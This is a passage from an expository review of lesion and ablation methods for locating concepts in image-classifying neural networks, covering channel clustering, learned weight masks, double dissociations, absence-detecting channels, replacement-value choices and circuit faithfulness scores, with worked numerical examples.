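A group can also come from the network's connections alone, with no pictures at all. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph in which every channel is a node. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that connect them. They then divided the channels into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them, by looking for a division that makes

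½ Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

as small as possible. Here W is the total strength of the links that leave cluster X_i, and vol is the total strength of all the links of its channels. In another version they linked channels whose activations rose and fell together.

They used 32 clusters for the ImageNet networks. Because a cluster can span several layers, they split each one by layer and tested the pieces separately. In a layer of 512 channels, a piece therefore has at least 16 channels on average. They compared the effect of removing each piece with the effect of removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. With 19 random groups, the smallest possible p-value for a single piece is 1/20, or 0.05, so they combined the results over all the pieces of a network.

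They measured the overall drop in accuracy and also the spread between classes, which is the largest class drop minus the smallest. If *x* is the damage from a piece and μ the average damage from its random groups, their comparison score is

2x / (x + μ)

A score of 1 means the two are equal, and a score of 1.2 means the piece did 1.5 times as much damage. The table gives the range of average scores over the four versions of the clustering.

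| Network | Overall drop | Spread between classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06 to 1.21 | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.70 |

In VGG-16, removing a typical cluster did more damage than removing random channels, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. In the other two networks, removing a typical cluster did slightly or much less damage than removing random channels, although unusually many individual clusters did more. The typical cluster was no more class-specific than a random group in any of the three networks.

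The channels in a cluster still tend to respond to related things. Hod and colleagues also generated pictures to excite all of a cluster's channels at once, and in VGG-16 these excited the clusters more strongly than similar pictures excited random groups. If the channels respond to textures or shapes that many classes share, removing a cluster should slightly harm recognition of many classes, as it did.

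The spread is a poor measure of specificity when there are many classes, though, because it depends only on the two most extreme ones. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chance can produce a spread of about 20 points. Removing a cluster could lower accuracy by 10 points on every dog breed and still produce a smaller spread than removing a random group that happened to lower accuracy by 15 points on one class. Listing the classes that each cluster harmed, as Prince and colleagues did, would show that the harm was concentrated in dog breeds.

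Redundant channels could also distort the results, because channels with similar weights tend to fall into the same cluster. Hod and colleagues tried to check this with networks trained without dropout or weight penalties, which should have fewer redundant channels. But in their appendix they report identical numbers for these networks in the removal test and the test with generated pictures, so at least one set must be a mistake.

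### Masks that leave out one class

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, let training decide what to remove. They kept all of a network's weights fixed and learned an on-off switch for each one, so that weight w_i becomes

w_i′ = w_i · b_i, with b_i equal to 0 or 1

Each switch has a number l_i that determines its probability of being on, which starts at 0.9. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

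classification loss + α Σ_i l_i

The second term penalizes keeping a weight, so the mask should keep only the weights that the task needs. The experimenters raise α until accuracy on the full task starts to fall, then lower α a little.

They applied this to CIFAR-10. First they trained a control mask on all ten classes. Then, for each class, they trained a mask on the other nine. A mask trained without airplane photographs could cut the connections to the "airplane" output, which would reveal nothing about the rest of the network. To prevent this, they always used the control mask for the last layer.

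In a small network with four convolutional layers, the class left out lost 40 to 60% of its accuracy compared with the control mask. In ResNet-110, which has 93% accuracy when intact, the loss reached almost 100%. The other classes lost little. By this measure, the damage was more selective than in any other experiment in this section. This selectivity surprised Csordás and colleagues because convolutional networks are supposed to rely on features that classes share.

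When a class's own weights were removed, the network mistook its images for classes with shared features. It labeled airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often have a blue background. It tended to confuse cats and dogs with each other, and removing the weights for one improved accuracy on the other. The confusions were similar in all the networks tested, so they probably reflect the photographs more than the architecture.

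The small network lost roughly 30 to 40% more per class when it had been trained with dropout. In the bed-channel experiments, dropout instead made single channels less important. The two findings are compatible if the network has copies of its evidence, as Morcos and colleagues suggested, because a mask can switch off all the copies at once.

Csordás and colleagues describe the weights that disappear as solely responsible for the missing class. The way the masks are trained gives two reasons to doubt this. One is that the loss rewards getting rid of the class. Suppose a photograph of a bird gives "bird" a logit of 5 and "airplane" a logit of 4, and that all the other logits are negligible. The classification loss is

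ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31

If switching off some weights lowers the "airplane" logit to 0, the loss falls to ln(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.007. Training will therefore favour switching those weights off, even if they also help a little with other classes. Training the control mask creates no such incentive, because the network must still recognise airplanes with that mask applied. Leaving the "airplane" logit out of the loss would remove the incentive and make the comparison fairer.

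The other reason is that the masks remove redundant weights. If two sets of weights can both detect wings, the control mask may keep only one, since keeping both incurs a larger penalty. The nine-class mask can drop both. The experiment then shows that the network can't recognize airplanes when neither set remains, but removing the set in the control mask from the intact network might do no harm.

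Csordás and colleagues found evidence of such spares in a simpler task. They trained networks to do two separate additions and found a mask that picked out the weights used for one of them. When they removed those weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, the networks still got about 90% of the answers right on that addition. They suggest that the hidden layers contained several subnetworks that could each perform it.

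### How unevenly random damage falls

Removing channels at random can lower accuracy far more for one class than for others. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three small networks, one each on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing. Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 channels and two fully connected layers. The researchers removed a random half of one layer, recorded the change in accuracy for each class, and repeated this 100 times with different random halves.

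In one removal from the first layer of the network for Japanese characters, one class lost 30.9 points and another lost 0.4. Each class had about 1,000 test images, so chance differences between images can't explain a gap that large. In the network for digits, "7" lost the most on average and "3" the least, although the two are about equally easy to separate from the other digits.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network may use more of its capacity for "7", or that it represents "3" more redundantly. They also tested whether classes that were harder for the intact network were more sensitive to removal. The correlations were 0.60 for the characters, 0.48 for the clothing and 0.26 for the digits, but with only ten classes in each network, none was statistically significant. Such a relationship would be expected if harder classes have narrower margins.

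A large loss in one class could therefore just mean that the class is fragile. Prince and colleagues can rule this out because they compared two removals on the same ten classes. If those classes were fragile, removing the scene units should have harmed them too. Csordás and colleagues made every class the target in turn, and the class left out always lost heavily. Hod and colleagues' comparison with random groups also accounts for fragile classes, which would widen the spread for random groups as well as for clusters.

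Across these experiments, the damage was most selective when the choice of what to remove depended most on categories. The masks were trained on labels for the same ten classes used in the test, and they removed one class at a time. The localizer used only broad categories, and removing the units it identified harmed sets of related classes, such as dog breeds. The wiring clusters were chosen without using categories, and removing them harmed classes about as evenly as random removal did, or more evenly.

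The results may mean that networks contain specialised groups but strong connections don't identify them, because a channel for fur has to connect to channels for many animals. Alternatively, methods that use labels may partly create the selectivity they find. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they also differ in network size, number of classes and amount removed. Doing so would require comparing groups of equal size, chosen by each method from the same network and scored on the same classes.

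Meyes and colleagues made a small part of that comparison in their network for classifying clothing. They identified the units that responded most strongly to a class, those that responded most selectively to it, and those whose individual removal most selectively harmed its recognition. The three sets differed. This seems to support choosing units by preference less than the results of Prince and colleagues, who found that activity predicted damage fairly well. But Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of units, and redundancy hides less of the damage when a group is removed than when a single unit is.

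## What a lost class implies about where a concept is encoded

Suppose that removing 20 channels makes a network fail on minivans but keep its accuracy on the other classes, while removing equally active control sets does much less damage. This does not prove that the network encodes minivans in those 20 channels. A few networks small enough to work out by hand show how that conclusion can be wrong.

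### Two channels and one class

Let two channels, a₁ and a₂, both have the value 5 on a photograph of a minivan, and let the "minivan" logit depend on them in one of three ways:

| "Minivan" logit | Intact | Without a₁ | Without a₂ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the larger of the two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| the smaller of the two | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half their sum | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the logit is the larger value, an experimenter who removes one channel at a time will find nothing, although removing both destroys the class. If it is the smaller value, removing either channel destroys the class, so each looks like the place where the network keeps "minivan". But a₁ might respond to windows and a₂ to wheels, in which case neither encodes minivans and the concept first appears when the next layer combines them. A convolutional network needs only one extra ReLU channel to compute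 either rule:

max(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + max(0, a₂ − a₁)

min(a₁, a₂) = a₁ − max(0, a₁ − a₂)

Accuracy may not show which rule the network follows. Suppose the minivan logit is half the sum of the two channels. If the strongest rival class has a logit of 2, the network still recognises the minivan after losing either channel, so the channels look redundant. If the rival's logit is 3, losing either channel changes the answer, so both seem necessary.

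Removing the channels singly and together, and recording the logit *L* each time, separates the three cases:

I = L(intact) − L(without a₁) − L(without a₂) + L(without both)

This is −5 for the larger value, +5 for the smaller and 0 for half the sum. Neuroscientists look for the same evidence of redundancy in brains. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* describes a deficit that appears only after particular combinations of lesions as a hallmark of degeneracy, in which different structures can do the same job. However, a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs to test, and testing them all would still miss three copies of a channel, because removing any two leaves the third.

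Averaging over combinations of lesions can hide differences that are visible when each combination is examined separately. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* discusses a way to divide the credit for a behaviour among brain regions. The standard measure of this kind, the Shapley value, is the average amount a part adds over all the orders in which the parts could be restored. Suppose a logit depends on two channels, each with a value of 5 when intact and 0 when removed. If the logit is the larger of the two values, the first channel restored adds 5 and the second adds nothing. If it is the smaller value, the first adds nothing and the second adds 5. If it is half the sum, each adds 2.5. Each channel's Shapley value is 2.5 in all three cases.

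### Equal damage, unequal losses

Suppose that removing a set of channels lowers the leads of two classes, minivan and goldfish, over their rivals by 1.0 each. The network now misclassifies a minivan photograph if the correct class led by 0.6, but it still recognizes a goldfish photograph if the correct class led by 4.0. Accuracy falls only for minivans, even though the channels contributed equally to both answers.

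The same happens with whole classes. If the leads are normally distributed across photographs with a standard deviation of 2, and average 1 for minivans and 5 for goldfish, the network recognises 69% of the minivans and 99% of the goldfish. Taking 1.0 off every lead reduces these figures to 50% and 98%, a drop of 19 points for minivans and about 2 for goldfish. If the removal took 3.0 from the goldfish instead, their drop would be 15 points, still smaller than the minivans' 19 even though the goldfish lost three times as much evidence.

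For example, removing the bed channel lowered accuracy more for "youth hostel" than for "bedroom", but that alone can't show that the channel contributes more to recognising youth hostels. An experimenter would need the average fall in the margin for each class to show that.

### What several classes reveal together

A loss in one class is also weak evidence of which concept the channels carried. The table gives the losses to expect from removing four kinds of channel, assuming that every class depends on its parts and none has a very wide margin.

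| Channel removed | "minivan" | "mountain bike" | "greenhouse" | "teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | falls | falls | holds | holds |
| window | falls | holds | falls | holds |
| whole car | falls | holds | holds | holds |
| vertical edge | falls | falls | falls | falls |

Accuracy on minivans falls in every row, so an experimenter who tests only minivans can't tell a wheel channel from an edge detector. Testing three more classes is enough to tell all four cases apart. In general, if each class either "falls" or "holds", *K* classes allow 2^K patterns of loss, although real drops vary in size and seldom fit these two categories.

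Testing more classes helps only if they separate parts that usually occur together. Cabs, minivans and pickups all share wheels, windows and tarmac, so testing all three is hardly better than testing one. Mountain bikes are useful because they have wheels but no windows, and often appear away from roads. The pattern of harmed classes can also show that a channel has more than one role. If removing a channel harms recognition of sports cars and several dog breeds, no single part is a likely explanation, and the channel may well be one of those in which InceptionV1 mixes car and dog features.

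### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have argued about such inferences for decades. In a single dissociation, damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and a double dissociation adds a second region where damage does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example of a double dissociation, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

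*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which applies these methods to artificial networks, treats a single dissociation as inconclusive and a double one as stronger evidence. A single dissociation is weak because, as in the margin example, the minivans may simply have been easier to lose. A double dissociation rules that out. Suppose two removals differed only in how much they damaged the network overall, and both classes lost accuracy as the damage grew. If removing set A lowered accuracy on minivans more than removing set B did, A would be the more damaging removal and should lower accuracy on goldfish at least as much as B, but in a double dissociation it lowers it less.

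Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't show that two classes use separate channels. Suppose minivans and goldfish both lead by 2. Removing set A lowers the minivan lead by 3 and the goldfish lead by 1, and removing set B does the opposite. The network then loses only minivans without A and only goldfish without B, although both classes use both sets.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) found something similar in a network that learned to map written words to meanings. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. Neither set of connections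 was a module for one kind of word, and random damage to either set could produce either deficit.

Chance can produce double dissociations too. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that random removals lower the accuracy of two classes by amounts that vary independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points each. The difference between the two drops then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Among 1,000 random removals, the most lopsided one in each direction will on average lower one class's accuracy by about 14 points more than the other's, and an experimenter who reports only those two has a double dissociation. Comparing them with the other 998 would expose the problem, but testing them on new photographs might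 not, because each removal may really have done more harm to one class.

Accidents of this kind should be rarer in networks that spread each class over many channels. If a class draws on 25 channels whose contributions have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, removing a random half of the channels removes 50% of the class's evidence on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 2,500 such channels, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

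The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal structure, and that researchers need to judge each case alongside other evidence. Image networks are easier to judge than patients in one respect, because they can't reorganise after damage unless somebody retrains them. *Systemic neuropsychology* lists reorganisation after an injury among the possible causes of a double dissociation.

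Sometimes the opposite error occurs, and channels hide a separation that exists. Let a network represent the strength of car evidence, *c*, and dog evidence, *d*, in two channels before the ReLU, where values can be negative:

a₁ = c + d and a₂ = c − d

The next layer can recover the evidence for cars, *c*, as (a₁ + a₂)/2 and the evidence for dogs, *d*, as (a₁ − a₂)/2. Removing either channel halves the recovered *c* in a photograph of a car and the recovered *d* in a photograph of a dog, so neither removal dissociates the two classes. But removing the layer's activity along the direction (1, 1) erases only *c*, and removing it along (1, −1) erases only *d*.

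*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests for separation in this way, counting two subspaces (sets of directions in a layer) as modular if removing either one impairs its own computation and preserves the other's. It scores how separate they are by how much each removal impairs the intended computation and how much it impairs the other.

The freedom to choose directions makes double dissociations easier to find, however, and in some layers algebra guarantees them. ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 logits from 2,048 channel averages. If **u** is a direction of length 1 and **w**_c holds the weights of class *c*, removing **u** changes that class's logit by

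−(**u** · **a**)(**w**_c · **u**)

With 2,048 dimensions, an experimenter can choose a direction **u** at right angles to the weights of the other 999 classes, so that removing it changes only one logit. Such a direction exists for every class whose weights aren't a linear combination of the others', so a double dissociation between two such directions is not evidence of how the network came to recognise either class. Directions from an earlier layer's response to photographs make a more meaningful test.

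### Lesions in a chip that runs video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, down to its 3,510 transistors, and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

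| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| stopped two games | 200 |
| stopped one game | 186 |
| stopped no game | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Removing some of the 186 transistors stopped only one game, and removing others stopped only another, so the chip shows double dissociations between games. Jonas and Kording call the usual inference, that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders. Whether a game needs a particular transistor presumably depends on which instructions it runs while starting up, and the pattern probably wouldn't carry over to other games. Jonas and Kording also found a few transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen,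 although none of them was directly involved in setting it.

An image network differs from the chip in two relevant ways. Engineers designed the chip without these games in mind, whereas training adjusts a network's weights to the classes that the experimenter tests, so a channel could serve a single class. The chip also has little redundancy. Damaging a single transistor stopped all the games in 44% of cases, while removing a single channel from an image network hardly changes its overall accuracy.

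The example still shows that a part can be necessary for one behaviour and not others without being specialised for it. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, instead of running a game that needs many. Composite pictures like those in CatFish bring image experiments closer to this, because the experimenter chooses which objects each picture contains.

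### Channels that signal an absence

The concepts discussed so far contribute to an answer by being present. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) examines channels that become more active when a concept is absent. Such a channel needs a negative weight from a channel that detects the concept, and something else to excite it.

Their example is telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel. Let *c* be a channel for reddish coats and *s* one for spaniel snouts, and let the next layer compute

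z = max(0, c − s)

A setter with *c* = 6 and *s* = 0 gives *z* = 6, and a spaniel with *c* = 6 and *s* = 5 gives *z* = 1. If *z* raises the "Irish setter" logit, removing *z* will make the network worse at recognizing setters, and the photographs that activate *z* most will show setters. An experimenter would probably label it "setter coat" and miss that it also depends on the absence of a spaniel snout.

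Removing the snout channel is misleading in a different way. Setting *s* to zero changes nothing on photographs of setters, where it was already zero, so the class "Irish setter" keeps its accuracy. On spaniels, *z* rises to 6 and the network may call them setters. The table of class drops would therefore link the snout channel to spaniels alone, although the network also relies on *s* being zero to recognise setters. This use would show up only as more false alarms, in which other photographs are wrongly labelled "Irish setter".

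Training does produce such circuits. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell whether a picture had one green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones, or no green pixel at all. In the trained network, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green.

They then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 photographs that activate it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the patches that activate the channel least.

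| Network | Average activation, unaltered | With random patch | With least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG-19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues say that a channel encodes the absence of a concept whenever the concept lowers its activation at all. Almost any filter with negative weights will have some pattern that does this, so the size of the fall is better evidence than these counts. In ResNet-50, the fall was large in the first and last of the four stages they tested and much smaller in the middle two.

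Suppressing channels with pasted patches changes fewer of the network's answers than it first appears to. For every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. This changed 84% of the answers, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches show other objects, and the network can switch its answer to one of those. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any channel's activation, so that they could only suppress, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. They regard this as a conservative estimate because they chose the patches for only one channel.

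The presence of a concept can also support one class while its absence supports another. A further experiment used networks trained on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". After this correction, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, apparently because it still used a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising the use of both kinds of evidence raised the 17% to 43%.

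### Whole scenes in single channels

A channel's response may also seem to contain far more than the concept in its label. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, by Kaixiang Shu, reconstructs a picture from one channel at a time. The method sends the channel's activation backwards through the network, using the gradients for the input photograph, and rescales the signal at a few points.

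Pictures reconstructed from single deep channels show the whole scene, animal and background, and differ mainly in colour, texture and emphasis. For each photograph, Shu measured how much of the reconstructions' energy (the sum of their squared pixel values) lies in a single component they all share. The average was 77.4% for birds in one network and 95.9% for cats and dogs in another. If each channel really holds most of the scene, the network cannot encode a cat's tail only in a small group of channels.

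The channels themselves may not hold that much. The backward path runs through layers whose gradients depend on the photograph, so some of the scene can enter the picture along the way. Shu also trained the rescaling to make the weighted sum of the reconstructions match the photograph, which encourages them to look like it. Reconstructions of the birds scored 0.014 for similarity to the original without that training and 0.378 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

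The removal test doesn't depend on how faithful the pictures are. In the Birman experiment described earlier, Shu ranked the channels by how much of each channel's reconstruction energy fell on the cat's tail. The table gives the average probability of "Birman" for three orders of removal.

| Order of removal | 40% of channels removed | 70% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| most concentrated on the tail first | 0.84 | 0.61 |
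| random | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| least concentrated on the tail first | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The channels therefore differ in influence, even if their reconstructions share most of their content. But the evidence for Birmans is spread across many channels. When Shu removed the 70% of channels most concentrated on the tail, the rest still gave the correct breed an average probability of 0.61.

The figures don't show that the influential channels encode tails. A channel whose energy falls on the tail may respond to the cat more than to the background, and ranking channels by the face or paws might have given much the same curves. Shu also doesn't give probabilities for other breeds, so the channels may matter just as much for any long-haired cat.

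### Telling local, shared and distributed encoding apart

A concept's encoding is local if a few channels represent it and little else, shared if those channels are also used for other concepts or classes, and distributed if many channels each represent a small part of it. Removing channels at random can distinguish some of these cases. In each of many trials, the experimenter removes each channel of a layer with probability *q* and records how much the logit falls.

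| The logit depends on | Average loss | With q = 0.1 | In a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| one channel | q | 10% | all or nothing |
| the larger of two equal channels | q² | 1% | all or nothing |
| the smaller of two equal channels | 1 − (1 − q)² | 19% | all or nothing |
| the sum of 100 equal channels | q | 10% | usually 7 to 13% |

A local concept and a distributed one have the same average loss, so we tell them apart by how much the loss varies between draws. In a real network, rival logits fall as well, so the margin is a better measure than the logit. Later layers also distort the change, so a small *q* is safer than a large one.

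In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a more direct test. If networks rely on single channels for a feature such as curves, removing a curve-selective channel should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the channel's selectivity. If networks instead rely on combinations of channels, removing a direction that mixes several channels should lower accuracy more than removing any one of them.

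The expected difference is easy to calculate if the layer responds to curves along a unit vector **u** and the next layer reads the feature along the same direction. Removing **u** eliminates the whole signal, while removing channel *k* eliminates a fraction u_k² of it. That fraction is 100% if channel *k* alone carries the feature and 1% if it is one of a hundred channels that carry it equally.

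Comparing classes shows whether an encoding is local or shared. If removing a few channels lowers the margin of every class with wheels and of no other class, the network shares a wheel detector among those classes. If removing the channels also harms recognition of dogs, but removing the car direction does not, cars and dogs share channels but have separate directions. The comparison should include false alarms, because a class that depends on a channel being inactive won't lose accuracy when that channel is removed.

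These tests all measure what the network uses. An experimenter can also fit new weights to the remaining channels, as Dipani and Ratan Murty did, to find out whether the concept is present elsewhere.

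## How results change with the procedure

All these inferences start from a measured drop in performance, and the size of that drop depends partly on the experimenter's method. Two teams could remove the same 20 channels from the same network and report different drops because one replaced the channels' outputs with zeros and the other replaced them with averages. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language models, but a few experiments have tested image networks directly.

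### When zeroing does more than delete

Suppose a channel responds to overall brightness, and its activation *a* lies between 4 and 6 on every photograph. The next layer has a channel that supports "teapot":

z = max(0, 4 − a)

On real photographs *z* is always zero, so the network doesn't use the brightness channel along this route. Setting *a* to zero raises *z* to 4, and the network may start to misclassify minivans as teapots, although it has lost no information it was using. Replacing *a* with its average, 5, leaves *z* at zero and the output unchanged.

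Mean ablation can cause the same problem. If a channel is 0 on half of the photographs and 10 on the rest, its average is 5, a value it never takes. A later layer that computes a − 2·max(0, a − 5) gets 0 for both of the usual values, but 5 after mean ablation. Zero, by contrast, is a common value for many channels in a convolutional network, because the ReLU outputs it whenever the filter's pattern is absent. But setting a channel to zero may still create an unusual combination of activations, for example if the wheel channel is zero while the channels for windows and car bodies are fully active.

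*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two kinds of damage that removing part of a network can cause, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the remaining activations.

To reduce spoofing, they look for the constant that does the least damage. If M(x) is the intact network's output on input *x*, and M(x, a) its output with the component fixed at *a*, the optimal value is

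a* = the value of *a* that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where L measures the difference between two outputs and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can beat a*. Resampling uses a different constant each time, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage beyond the minimum is therefore spoofing, since a* carries no more information about the input than zero does. Some spoofing may remain even at the minimum, because later layers might respond to every possible value as if it meant something.

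There is usually no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, allows up to 1,000 such steps and stops earlier if the loss on separate validation examples has not improved for 150 steps. A formula does exist when a logit is *w* times the channel's average activation *a*, plus terms that don't involve the channel. Fixing *a* at *c* then gives an average squared error of

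w² E[(a − c)²] = w² [σ² + (μ − c)²]

which is smallest at c = μ. By this measure, mean ablation is already optimal in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1. In earlier layers the ReLUs that follow can make another value better.

Li and Janson compared the damage from different replacement values in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the minimum damage, which comes from optimal ablation, was 11% of the damage from zeroing, 18% of the damage from resampling and 33% of the damage from using the mean. By this estimate, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with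 a reference ranking, made by replacing activations with those from the same sentence with other names. The correlation with the reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

The proportions could be quite different for image channels that are often zero anyway. But Kousar and Zia found a similar result in the smallest MambaVision model, where a shuffled disturbance did as much harm as removing the block.

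Optimal ablation can mislead in a class-by-class test, because the best constant depends on the photographs used to choose it. Suppose a wheel channel averages 8 on minivans and close to 0 on most other classes. A constant chosen on minivans alone will probably be near 8, so the network keeps its usual evidence for minivans and removing the channel seems to have little effect. Using the channel's average over minivans causes the same problem. In a test that keeps only the circuit, constants fitted to minivans could even push every answer towards "minivan", and an empty circuit would then pass. Choosing the constants on photographs of all classes avoids both problems.

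Spoofing also biases the two kinds of test in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation can put a network into unfamiliar states, but argue that this should lower a circuit's score much more often than raise it. This reasonably defends tests that keep only the circuit, except when a circuit gains accuracy by favouring its own class. In a removal test, the same disruption makes the circuit look more important than it is.

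### Cutting the object out of the photograph

With images, the replacement activations can come from the same scene without the object. Żukowska and colleagues did this in two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other a version of CLIP. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly and a copy of each in which software had removed the object and filled the gap. They then tested the connections one at a time, replacing each connection's signal with its signal from the object-free copy. If this barely changed the target logit, they removed the connection permanently.

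In the ImageNet transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept almost perfect accuracy on their class. The best rival method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections to reach similar accuracy.

Unlike fitted constants, this kind of replacement can't push every photograph towards "minivan", because with an empty circuit the network gives its normal answer to the object-free picture. Most of the replacement activations are also plausible for the scene. However, the network still receives an unusual mixture, because some connections carry activations from the picture with the car and others carry activations from the empty road. Cutting out the object may also leave traces of it, such as its shadow. In Li and Janson's terms this is only a partial ablation, because the replacement depends on the input and may carry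 information about it.

Gao and colleagues tried matched pairs in their language models and found good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were less satisfying. Circuits found this way can leave out anything both members of a pair share, such as the road behind a car.

Żukowska and colleagues also ran a test that shows how much of an effect can come from the procedure itself. They gave CLIP harmless photographs to match with captions, some of which contained an inserted word for something dangerous. Weakening the signals in a circuit for rifles, revolvers or assault rifles reduced the rate of matches with the altered captions from 11.7% to about 5%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections reduced it to about 9%. About 40% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

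### Scores that depend on the test

A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined such scores for language models and found them highly sensitive to changes in the method that seem minor. They list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

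- how finely to divide the network into components
- whether to replace units, connections or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to replace them at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to damage a run on normal input or repair a run on altered input
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

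Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. An average over similar inputs removes what varies among them but keeps what they share, so if all the reference sentences have the same grammar, the circuit doesn't need to process grammar. In an image network, a circuit tested against object-free copies only has to detect the object. If the replacements come from random photographs, the circuit may also have to detect the road, so the two tests can find different circuits that are both correct.

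The result can also depend on how a paper averages across photographs. A common score is the circuit's lead for the right answer divided by the full network's lead. Suppose the full network leads by 10 on one photograph and by 1 on another, and the circuit leads by 5 and 2. The circuit recovers 50% and 200% of the two leads, an average of 125%, so it seems to outperform the network. But dividing the circuit's total lead by the network's gives 7/11, or 64%, which is well short of the network's performance.

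Results for image networks also depend on at least some of these choices. In the Certified Circuits experiments, ranking channels by activation instead of relevance gave much larger circuits that could still recognise other classes. The most extreme example is the language-model comparison between keeping whole units and keeping only the selected connections.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

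Even with a fixed procedure, a new sample of photographs can produce a different circuit. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different set of 128 photographs each time. Two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity *J* of 0.6 to 0.8. If they are equally large, the share of connections they have in common is

2J / (1 + J)

or 75 to 89%. The similarity increased steadily as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128. Connections that start from attention heads varied most.

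Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy in the network. Some of it may instead come from the search, because an early choice between two similar connections affects which later ones are kept. Removing each of the two connections alone, and then both together, would help distinguish these explanations. The repeated circuits are also a useful baseline for comparing classes. A similarity of 0.6 between the circuits for corgis and poodles would mean little if two corgi circuits were no more alike.

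A circuit can also combine several mechanisms without any sign of it in the score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. On their scale, 1 means that a circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. In an 8-billion-parameter model, these were the scores:

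| Circuit found from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that the tasks need largely different circuits, but an experimenter who had only the last row would probably conclude that one circuit does both. Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of single tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of those pairs.

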